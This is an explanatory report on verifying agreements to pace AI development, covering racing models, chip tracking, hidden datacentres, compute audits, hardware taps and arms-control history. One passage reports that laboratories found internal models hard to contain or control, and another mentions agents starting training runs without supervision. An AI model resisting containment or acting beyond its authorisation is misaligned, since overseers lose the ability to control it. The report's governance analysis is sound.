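As an illustration, suppose α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, and the hazard is a constant λ whenever a released model is ahead of safety knowledge. The two cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. This example is not from the paper, although one of the paper's figures uses the same growth and discount parameters.

Write V for the value of pacing for ever, per unit of current profit. (The paper calls it P(0), which has nothing to do with the payoff P.) Profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.5 while the firms pace, so

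V = 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4.

B(L) is the value of secretly racing when the rival reacts after a lag of L. It counts profits from the release of the first model built at full speed. For the next L units of time, the rival's released models are still the paced ones, so the racer's profits grow at α − βg = 1.5. After that, the models that the rival built at full speed come out too, and growth falls to α − β = 1. Taking account of discounting and the risk of disaster,

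B(L) = [1 − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L)]/(1.5 + λ) + e^(−(1.5 + λ)L)/(2 + λ).

Pacing holds as long as B(L) is no larger than V. At a hazard of 0.75, secret racing is worth 0.364 if the rival reacts at once and 0.444 if it never reacts. Setting B(L) equal to 0.4 gives

0.444 − 0.0808 × e^(−2.25L) = 0.4,

so e^(−2.25L) is 0.55 and L* is about 0.27 units of time.

| Hazard (λ) | Longest lag that allows pacing (L*) | Lead gained in that time | Lag as a share of the average wait for disaster |
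|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | – | – |
| 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 55% |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 83% |
| 1 or more | Any | – | – |

The units of time are arbitrary, so the last column compares the lag with the average time until disaster once a racing firm's models are in use. At a hazard of 0.75, that average is 1.33 units, and the rival has to notice the racing within a fifth of it. Over most of the middle range, detection has to be fairly quick relative to the average time until disaster. The tolerable lag becomes long only close to the upper cutoff, where a firm has hardly any reason to cheat.

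Faster safety research allows later detection, because a higher g makes the agreed pace less of a sacrifice and a secret racer pulls away from it more slowly. If g were 0.75 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. At a hazard of 0.75, pacing would then survive any lag, but it would not survive any if g were 0.25. Patience also allows later detection. With the hazard at 0.75 and g at 0.5, L* rises to 0.43 if the discount rate is 2 and falls to 0.12 if it is 6.

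This assumes that the firms start level with safety knowledge. If they are already ahead of it, they first have to pause until it catches up, forgoing growth while still facing the danger. At a hazard of 0.75, two tied firms would pause only if safety knowledge could catch up within about 0.085 units of time. If it needed longer, both would do better to keep racing, even if each could see everything the other did. An agreement made after a long race may therefore fail for reasons other than secrecy.

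Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators, because this shortens L. In the model, disclosure removes a cheating firm's hidden lead without harming honest firms. The model leaves out the trade secrets that a real company might give away.

### When nobody notices restraint

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. They study a different kind of delayed detection, in which a firm has stopped and its rival doesn't yet know.

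Two firms develop at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes only from development, so once both have stopped they are safe and keep earning from what they have built. At some point the technology becomes dangerous enough that each firm would rather stop if the other did. If each sees the other's decision immediately, neither develops past that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow.

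Suppose the rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, stopping alone is worse than racing, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium, one in which disaster is certain. But there are still other equilibria in which both firms stop.

Racing to ruin is an equilibrium if the rate at which news arrives is below

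rα/(λ − α + β).

In the paper's main example, r is 0.1, λ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, so the threshold is 1/15, which means an average delay of 15 units of time. This is surprisingly slow, because disaster strikes after one unit on average if either firm continues. The rival then has only about a 6 per cent chance of noticing before disaster. That is enough to make stopping worthwhile because stopping together is worth 10 per unit of current profit, while racing for ever is worth only about 1.18. A firm that stops and is never noticed still gets 0.74, so it risks little for a large possible gain. If racing were more attractive, the rival would have to notice sooner.

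Above the threshold, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium of this example. The firms may still go too far, because each wants to stop second and gain a lead while it waits for news of the other. Faster news makes this lead smaller. Under fairly general conditions, once news is fast enough, the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero roughly in proportion to the average delay.

### Doubts about the rival

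A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it learns. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but a project that wrongly believes it has solved alignment would look the same from outside. With the numbers above and an average delay of two units, their formulas give three ranges of trust:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Race until disaster in every equilibrium |
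| About 9% to 17% | Either stop together at once or race for ever |
| Above about 17% | Would stop first if the rival seemed likely to hold out |

In the highest range, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. If each thinks there is an even chance that the other is rational, the probability that neither ever stops is at most about 4 per cent in any equilibrium. These thresholds are low, and the tolerable delay is long, because racing is worth so little in the example.

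Better monitoring can make things worse when trust is low. Suppose each firm sees about an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. If news of the other's actions takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the two can agree to stop at once. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, each prefers to keep racing for a while to see whether the other has stopped. Both firms reason this way, so neither stops, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If the average delay is below about 0.56, a firm does better to stop first and rely on the other to follow.

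If two distrustful governments agreed to begin a pause on the same day, and inspectors reported within a week, each government might be tempted to wait for the first report before stopping. They could avoid this by letting inspectors confirm that both were ready before either had to stop, though the paper does not model that arrangement.

Good news was a poor basis for cooperation in the repeated game, but news that a rival has stopped works here because stopping is permanent, so one report is enough. A real AI company could resume work the day after inspectors left. Its rivals would need continuing evidence that its chips were idle or doing permitted work, which is much harder to provide than proof of a single event.

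Fudenberg and Koh expect that if stops are reversible, the threat to resume could persuade firms to stop earlier, but could also prolong a race past the point where permanent stops would have ended it. They also consider the case where danger persists after development ends because the systems already built remain risky. In that case, the danger restrains firms by how fast it grows, not by how large it is. If existing systems are already very dangerous, firms have less of a future to protect and so less reason to stop.

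### A sudden, decisive build

Neither paper includes the sudden breakout that worries Aschenbrenner and Ash. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, progress is smooth, a lead stays the same size once the rival reacts, and the trailing firm keeps earning. Tan, by contrast, assumes the second to finish gets almost nothing.

The maximum lag L* therefore does not apply to a decisive build, because it depends on the rival's ability to reduce the cheat's profits after a late discovery. If a lead of K months of full-speed progress decides the race, and the agreed pace is a fraction g of full speed, the rival has to discover the build and respond within K/(1 − g) months. If the decisive lead is six months, a secret builder needs 12 months to gain it when the agreed pace is half of full speed, but only six under a complete pause. A slowdown gives the others longer to catch a cheat than a full pause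 does, although it also brings everyone closer to a dangerous system. If AI speeds up its own development, a lead grows by itself and the time is shorter in both cases.

The result for low hazards still holds. If racing openly is better than pacing, racing in secret is at least as attractive, and a decisive prize makes it more so. Pacing at high hazards can also hold without a later round, because it does not rely on punishment. But the hazard would have to outweigh the value of winning the race, not just some extra profit, so the cutoff would be higher than (1 − g)α.

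Restraint must be at least as visible in a decisive race. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops unnoticed loses some profit while it waits. A country that stopped while its rival finished a decisive system would lose far more, so it would need faster confirmation that the rival had stopped too.

The fixed lag may be the model's least realistic assumption when a project is secret. In the model, a firm has to release its AI systems to profit from them, and the release reveals what it has done. But a government that wants a military advantage could hide a system until it was ready to use it, and a company could use an unreleased system to speed up its own research. The lag would then last as long as the builder wanted, unless someone found the project another way.

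## Could a secret build be noticed in practice?

A government that hides an AI project still needs chips, electricity, a building and staff, and outsiders can look for traces of all these. Outsiders can find a known laboratory's data centres but cannot see what the chips inside are doing. Plan A, the proposed US–China agreement, is meant to address both problems. Inspectors would first find nearly all the chips and then watch how their owners use them.

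### Following the chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so governments could track new chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these plants could record each chip and check that it reached a declared data centre. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

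Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the number of chips in the largest hidden cluster.

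Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI searches satellite images, building permits and local legal documents for large data centres. The sites Epoch AI has found hold 15 per cent of the chips.

Under an agreement, governments could do much better, because they could demand the chipmakers' customer records. Scott Alexander, who contributed to Plan A, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that its designers expect to track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, write that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare.

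### Looking for hidden buildings

Researchers measure a site's computing power in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and must remove the same amount of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hotel or supermarket. At 100, the site has no distinctive external features.

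Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Between 335 and 1,325 known data centres use more than 10 megawatts, so a load of that size only narrows the search. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts. It also notes that the computation chips perform per watt rises about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the same computing power would need only about 32 megawatts after three years. The paper recommends monitoring off-grid generators as well as the grid.

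All of this concerns sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would struggle to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Their 10-megawatt limit is based on a single study that used public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

### People who talk

A hidden project also depends on engineers, builders and officials who know about it. The MIRI report rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible methods, and estimates that governments could have them ready within a year. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important. The article predicts that AI will make technical surveillance cheap but also flood the world with disinformation, and perhaps make electronic communications less secure.

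A secret project is much more likely to be exposed if many people know about it. Suppose each insider independently has a 2 per cent chance per year of exposing the project. With 50 insiders, the chance of exposure within a year is 64 per cent. With 10, it is 18 per cent. The true rate is unknown, and insiders are not independent if the same security service watches them all. Still, small projects are harder to discover through insiders as well as by satellite. If AI agents replace most of a project's staff, warnings from insiders will also become less likely.

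### How much could a state hide, and for how long?

A discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A* quotes the plan's estimate of how much computing power China could hide if it competently diverted chips for a year before the deal. The 80 per cent confidence interval is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million in the scenario at the start of 2029. These figures do not account for the chance that the United States finds the project later.

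The hidden project would be large by today's standards but small compared with its rivals. Replying to a reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the plan's team wrote that it would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The team estimates about a 10 per cent chance that such a project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 per cent chance that the deal itself collapses or seriously weakens by then.

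Alexander writes that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. A build that slow would not be hard to deter. In the earlier illustration, about a 17 per cent chance of detection per year was enough to deter a decisive build that had a 10 per cent chance of finishing each year.

These estimates warrant caution because they come from the people who designed the plan and are based on the assumption that the United States carries it out competently. A diversion also counts as hidden in these estimates until there is unambiguous evidence of it. A government could have ambiguous evidence much earlier, and in a stag hunt a strong suspicion may be enough to start a race.

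A breakout that uses declared chips could be far faster. Tom Davidson raises this possibility in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Plan A lets countries keep adding data centres, and lets companies study new algorithms that an international body may then forbid them to use. A country that broke the agreement could use all the forbidden algorithms at once on a huge stock of chips. Davidson thinks the country might have superintelligence within a week. Other countries would know where the chips were, but inspectors would have only days to notice the change and warn them.

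### Cheaper training makes smaller sites dangerous

A dangerous site can be smaller if training requires less computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which countries would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². The ban would already apply to a run like that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

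An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40 per cent of that. A site with 1,000 H100s could therefore reach the draft treaty's upper limit in about a month, and satellites would probably miss the site. The draft would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s, which are far too small for anyone to find from outside, so it relies on sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence services and whistleblowers as well as satellites.

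Frontier models need more than this, but perhaps less than many people assume. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates had usually been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most to recent progress. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year.

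The table combines the two figures to show how long a site would take to train a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today, if the sixfold improvement continued and the site's owners had access to it.

| | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| After one year | 16 months | 48 days | 5 days |
| After two years | 80 days | 8 days | Less than a day |
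| After three years | 13 days | 1 day | A few hours |

Within two or three years, then, a site too small for satellites to recognise could train a model as capable as those of 2026. It would not necessarily be able to overtake the frontier, because developers also need chips for the experiments that lead to a better model. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a small project would depend largely on methods that others had discovered.

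Cheaper training undermines a complete freeze more than a slowdown. If the permitted level of AI stays the same, smaller and smaller projects can exceed it as training gets cheaper. Plan A lets the permitted level rise, mainly by adding chips rather than improving algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, can spread to a hidden project.

Alexander accepts that verification will work only for a limited time. If university-grade hardware could train a dangerous model, a few scattered supercomputers would be enough, and no agreement between distrustful countries could rule them out. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect that as the necessary computing power falls, the search for hidden sites will fail first, while tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones should remain possible for longer.

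### What known laboratories have not released

Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests.

A company currently decides how long its AI system stays unreleased, and that time is the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Leaks to journalists can shorten the lag, but a rival can hardly base an agreement on leaks.

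Computing power is easier to check than capability. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size and speed of training resources, along with safety tests and their results, among the things one party might want to confirm about another. A limit on the computing power used for stronger models would slow a laboratory even if nobody could precisely measure the capability of its latest system.

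### Accounting for declared compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a system of accounts for this purpose. Each company logs every job on its chips, including the hours used, chip type and user. Research jobs also list their code and data, and jobs that run a model record which model it was. If an AI agent starts a job, the log links the job to that agent so an auditor can trace it.

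The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs by purpose. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, preparing data for them and running experiments to improve algorithms. A job that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. AI systems do part of the sorting and people do the rest. The company also estimates how much of its capacity is idle.

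The company publishes the totals, its methods and an estimate of the error at regular intervals, such as every two weeks. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it has classified as unrelated to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be selected. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that is not pacing uses 66 per cent of its computing power for capabilities. Under pacing, it uses 20 per cent for capabilities and 51 per cent for serving customers.

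Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version could withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat, but they argue that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then. If this means 6 per cent of the company's total, a company that reported using 20 per cent for capabilities might really be using 26 per cent, nearly a third more than it admitted. The extra 6 per cent would speed up its work but would not bring the share for capabilities back to 66 per cent.

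The error could still be as large as a hidden project in absolute terms. If a company owned a tenth of the world's AI computing power, 6 per cent of its capacity would be 0.6 per cent of the world total. That is well within the range that Plan A's designers think China could hide, and the company would have better staff and algorithms than a hidden Chinese project. Dean and Larsen worry most about research that companies classify wrongly and work done on somebody else's chips. They want companies to make explicit statements about both in documents that carry legal liability.

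A company might also split or alter a computing job to keep it below a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that cloud providers could probably detect this from information they can realistically collect. Their method needs the provider's cooperation, so it offers less protection if the developer is its own provider.

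Separating safety research from capabilities research is the hardest part of the accounting, because much of the work contributes to both. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a rule that would avoid most of these judgements. Companies would have to devote, for example, 70 per cent of their computing power to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research whose code and results they publish. A company that labelled capabilities research as safety research would have to publish it, so it would pay for all of the work and share the benefit with its competitors.

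Publication would not remove the problem entirely. The project assumes in its modelling that the safety work would still advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent of computing power on capabilities research would. Since the rule allows only 5 per cent for that research, the safety work would double the effective amount.

### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Auditors who see only a company's accounts have to trust that the logs are complete. The AI Futures Project would therefore give auditors the same access as a privileged employee, which Amodei has also proposed for outside evaluators. Independent evaluators such as METR could do the auditing. The project thinks that if the penalties for cheating were severe enough, interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient to check how companies divide their computing power.

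AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) extends the idea to rival governments in a proposal called Whole-Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work in each other's leading laboratories and data centres. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. They could also question staff and inspect the hardware. AI systems would search the records and flag possible violations for the inspectors.

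Much of the information needed to notice a secret build already exists. Companies keep logs of experiments to manage their chips, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data. Inspectors could start with the largest computing jobs and ask what each was for. They could also check how long AI agents work without supervision and whether agents start training runs themselves. Inspectors could monitor carefulness as well as speed, because they could see whether a laboratory had done the safety work it promised.

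Inspections would show each country the other's commercial secrets. AI Frontiers argues that states can already steal these secrets easily, since employees change jobs, discuss breakthroughs on internal channels and can be bribed or coerced. That may be right about today's companies, but inspections would still have some downside. Inspections that passed on the leader's methods could also narrow the gap between the rivals, which makes an agreement harder to sustain in Gan's model.

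### Checking the machines

Hardware checks are meant to show what chips are doing without revealing the models, data or customers' messages. The most developed proposals use network taps, devices on the cables that carry data into and out of a group of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes taps that compute a short code, called a hash, from everything that passes through. The hash does not reveal the data, but if the chips' owner later substitutes different data, the hash will no longer match.

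*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains how an inspector would use these hashes. The owner keeps the original data, and the inspector picks some records at random, which the owner must submit to a secure facility. The facility repeats the computation and reports only whether the result matches what the owner declared. If inspectors check one record in 1,000, a cheat that depends on 3,000 false records has about a 5 per cent chance of escaping detection. Training takes an enormous number of computations, so even light sampling could expose a secret training run.

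A simpler check limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Conventional training requires chips to share far more data than answering customers' questions does. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished the two. Engineers at the firms Ulyssean and Amodo have built prototype network taps, and Amodo has also built a prototype that limits data rates.

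Other researchers are trying to recognise training from its use of electricity. During training, many chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, about once a second in one example from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Serving customers produces no such rhythm in the paper's model. But the equipment between the chips and the meter can weaken the signal. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead measures the current that feeds individual chips. Its recordings from Nvidia H200s include training hidden within periods when the operator claimed to be serving customers. This is still laboratory work, and a country would have to let inspectors install the sensors.

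None of these systems is ready to enforce a treaty. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists unsolved problems with optical connections and doubts about how quickly factories could make enough secure taps. *Fides*, a paper on an open-source test version of one such tap, summarises Amodo's progress report on the 17 engineering tasks that the Plan A approach requires. Only four were under way, and most of the others had not started or were not on track. In an early test, Amodo took about 24 hours to prove that a rack of chips had erased its memory, and some memory remained uncleared.

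Cost is a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and then add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

### Ready now or years away?

Published judgements about readiness seem to conflict. AI Frontiers says inspectors could verify a slowdown without any new technology. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require its own companies to pace their AI development, with little preparation time. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today, though progress in AI could make it less effective.

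In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that countries could not verify compliance with rules on computation in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. Alexander is more optimistic, and thinks the equipment for Plan A would take one or two years.

The proposals differ mainly because one preserves more secrecy than the other. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use the data centres, and that inspectors must learn nothing sensitive. They also assume that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can train large models across many small sites. They therefore want specialised verification hardware in every data centre, and a facility that both sides trust to run confidential checks. The AI Frontiers proposal does not require this secrecy, so it can rely on people with passes and read-only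 accounts.

Both positions can therefore be correct. Governments could start inspections now if they were frightened enough to open their laboratories, but would have to wait if they insisted on secrecy. Sceptics of early inspection argue persuasively that neither country is likely to admit the other's officials to military sites. They also doubt that current privacy-preserving equipment could resist a state determined to defeat it.

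An early agreement could begin with inspectors and add better equipment later. Even perfect access to declared laboratories would not reveal an undeclared one, so inspectors would still need the chip records and the search for hidden sites. War on the Rocks describes data centres and their power supplies as moderately transparent, and treats it as a political judgement how much doubt a government should accept.

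### The activities that are hardest to see

Small-scale research into better algorithms is probably the hardest activity to observe. A few people can develop an idea with little equipment, and their tests may look like ordinary scientific computing. Their discovery may matter only later, when someone applies it on many chips. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They would enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers, because counting chips would reveal little.

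This weakness affects the other estimates too. If a secret group made training ten times as efficient, a hidden site would need a tenth as many chips to do the same work. The effect would be smaller if the group still needed large experiments to test whether its ideas worked at full scale. A hidden discovery is therefore most dangerous if its owners can quickly apply it in a large data centre, where inspectors have the best chance of noticing the change.

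The table summarizes the available evidence on how visible a secret build would be and how long it would take to discover. "No estimate" means that the sources discussed here give no figure for the time to discovery, though the table includes any related figures they give.

| Kind of secret build | Likely visibility | Likely delay before others notice |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared site with 100,000 or more H100-equivalents | High; difficult to conceal | No estimate |
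| Undeclared site with about 10,000 | Fairly high if nobody conceals it; uncertain otherwise | No estimate |
| Undeclared site with 1,000 or fewer | Low from outside; depends on sales records and informants | No estimate |
| State project using chips diverted before a deal | Moderate under Plan A | No estimate of the delay; about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert level unnoticed before 2040 |
| Unreleased model at a known laboratory, without inspectors | Low until release or a leak | Up to the company |
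| Extra capabilities research on declared chips | Moderate to high with audits; error of about 6% | About two weeks plus auditing time, if the logs are accurate |
| Sudden breakout on declared chips | High with continuous monitoring | No estimate; the build itself might take a week |
| Neglect of safety work at a known laboratory | Low from outside; moderate with inspectors | No estimate |
| Small-scale algorithm research | Very low | No estimate |

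## What do arms agreements show about secret violations?

No treaty yet limits AI development, so nobody can measure how long a violation would stay secret. The closest evidence comes from older weapons agreements, because historians can often tell when a violation began and when it was discovered.

### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of April 1972, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or producing biological weapons but has no system of inspections. The United States had already ended its own programme in November 1969, but *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the Soviet decision to build a new generation of biological weapons to between 1969 and 1971. The work began in about 1972, the year the Soviet Union signed the treaty, and used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses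 better suited to war.

*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories in the Soviet biological weapons programme. Many of them belonged to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Western governments had reasons for suspicion. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials lied about the cause. The United States protested, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave it no right to inspect the laboratory.

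The scale of the programme became clear only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, another senior manager, defected in 1992, and his book *Biohazard* describes a network of more than forty sites. The United States and Britain confronted Moscow in private in May 1990, but the programme continued until President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to stop in 1992 and publicly admitted that it had broken the treaty.

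This case suggests that insiders in a closed state may expose very little. FAS estimates that Biopreparat had 1,000 to 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens. If 1,000 of them worked for 17 years before the first one defected, each had about a 0.006 per cent chance per year of exposing the programme. The 2 per cent rate used earlier to illustrate leaks from an AI project would be more than 300 times too high for such a country.

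For the programme as a whole, one exposure in 17 years suggests, very roughly because it is a single case, a chance of exposure of about 6 per cent per year. That would be just enough to deter cheating in the ordinary repeated game with a discount factor of 0.9, but far below the 17 per cent needed to deter a decisive build with a 10 per cent chance of finishing each year. The West could tolerate discovering the Soviet programme 17 years late because biological weapons did not overturn the nuclear balance.

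### Inspectors who saw only the declared sites

Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. Under this treaty, most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the IAEA. Inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year. But the declared facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). The inspectors checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and did not search the other buildings.

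Davis and Kay, who were on the teams that later uncovered Iraq's hidden programme, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it cost $5–10 billion between 1981 and 1991 and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Its main method for producing bomb material was electromagnetic separation, which uses huge magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. Intelligence agencies and outside experts overlooked this method because the United States had used it during the Second World War and then abandoned it for a better one. Iraq could buy all the equipment without export licences. It ordered the magnets' iron cores from European foundries in a rough form that would not raise suspicion, then finished them at home.

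The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept inspections anywhere in the country. Even then, the first team found wrecked and emptied buildings in May but no proof. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team noticed a power supply far too large for that purpose. A defector then described the magnet programme, and reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs. On 28 June inspectors arrived unannounced at a military camp. Guards stopped them at the gate, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving at the back. Others followed the convoy and photographed the magnets. On 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment programmes.

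Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. According to FAS, a separate emergency plan might have produced enough for one small device by the end of 1991, but bombing in January destroyed the equipment it needed. The inspections had therefore missed a programme for about ten years, until it was perhaps two or three years from its goal. They might have kept missing it if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

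An AI agreement that covered only declared chips could fail in the same way. A determined government might also pay for a wasteful method, such as training across many small sites, and inspectors who looked only for the most efficient kind of site could miss it.

### Explosions that others can detect

A nuclear test is much harder to hide than a laboratory, because it shakes the ground and may release radioactive particles. Governments have tended to ban the tests they could detect. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Seismologists could not yet reliably tell smaller underground explosions from earthquakes, and the two superpowers could not agree on how many inspections to hold each year to check doubtful cases. A 1974 treaty then limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima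 bomb.

A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996. It is still not in force, but its sensor network already operates. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Baker finds no clear violation of any test ban, though experts still disagree about whether someone secretly tested a weapon in 1979.

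An AI agreement could likewise start with the largest training sites. But its limits may have to loosen as training gets cheaper, whereas limits on nuclear tests could tighten as seismologists got better at detecting explosions.

### Racing against a programme that had stalled

Secrecy can also lead a country to race against a rival that is not racing. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and did start work on its military uses. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up its leading role in the research, just as the American project was becoming a vast industrial effort.

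The Allies had no convincing evidence that Germany had stopped trying to build an atomic bomb until late 1944, when an intelligence team captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. The discovery changed little. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project because the German threat had gone, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan in August 1945. Proof that a rival has stopped may therefore need to arrive before a project acquires other purposes.

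The Soviet biological programme may have grown partly from a similar mistake. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas think Soviet officials increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed the United States was still making such weapons. The United States had publicly decided to stop, but the treaty gave the Soviet Union no way to check that it had. It is hard to tell how much this belief mattered because the Soviet records remain secret. Zilinskas also says that Soviet biologists promised new weapons partly to win support for genetic engineering, in which their country lagged behind.

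### Why states refuse to be inspected

Rivals could avoid both kinds of error by allowing inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom allow them because inspectors who can tell whether a state is arming can usually learn other things too, such as where it is weak and how best to attack it.

In their model, one state can try to arm in secret and another tries to find out. If the second state detects arming, it can attack or build up its own forces. The first state decides whether to admit monitors. A deal has to meet two requirements:

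- Monitoring must make detection likely enough that secret arming does not pay. This sets a minimum level of openness.
- Monitoring must not reveal so much that the other state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. This sets a maximum.

If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results still hold if both states can arm.

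In Gan's model, the upper bound on monitoring comes only from its cost in resources. The running example can show the effect of secrets. Suppose that inspections also give the inspecting country a chance z of learning enough to break the agreement and win the race. If it breaks the agreement, it gets 3.2 with probability z and otherwise 1.0, because its rival races too. It will keep the agreement only if

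3.2z + 1.0(1 − z) ≤ 2.5,

so z can be at most 68 per cent. The inspected country would probably insist on a much lower figure, since it would be left with 0.6 if it had misjudged its rival.

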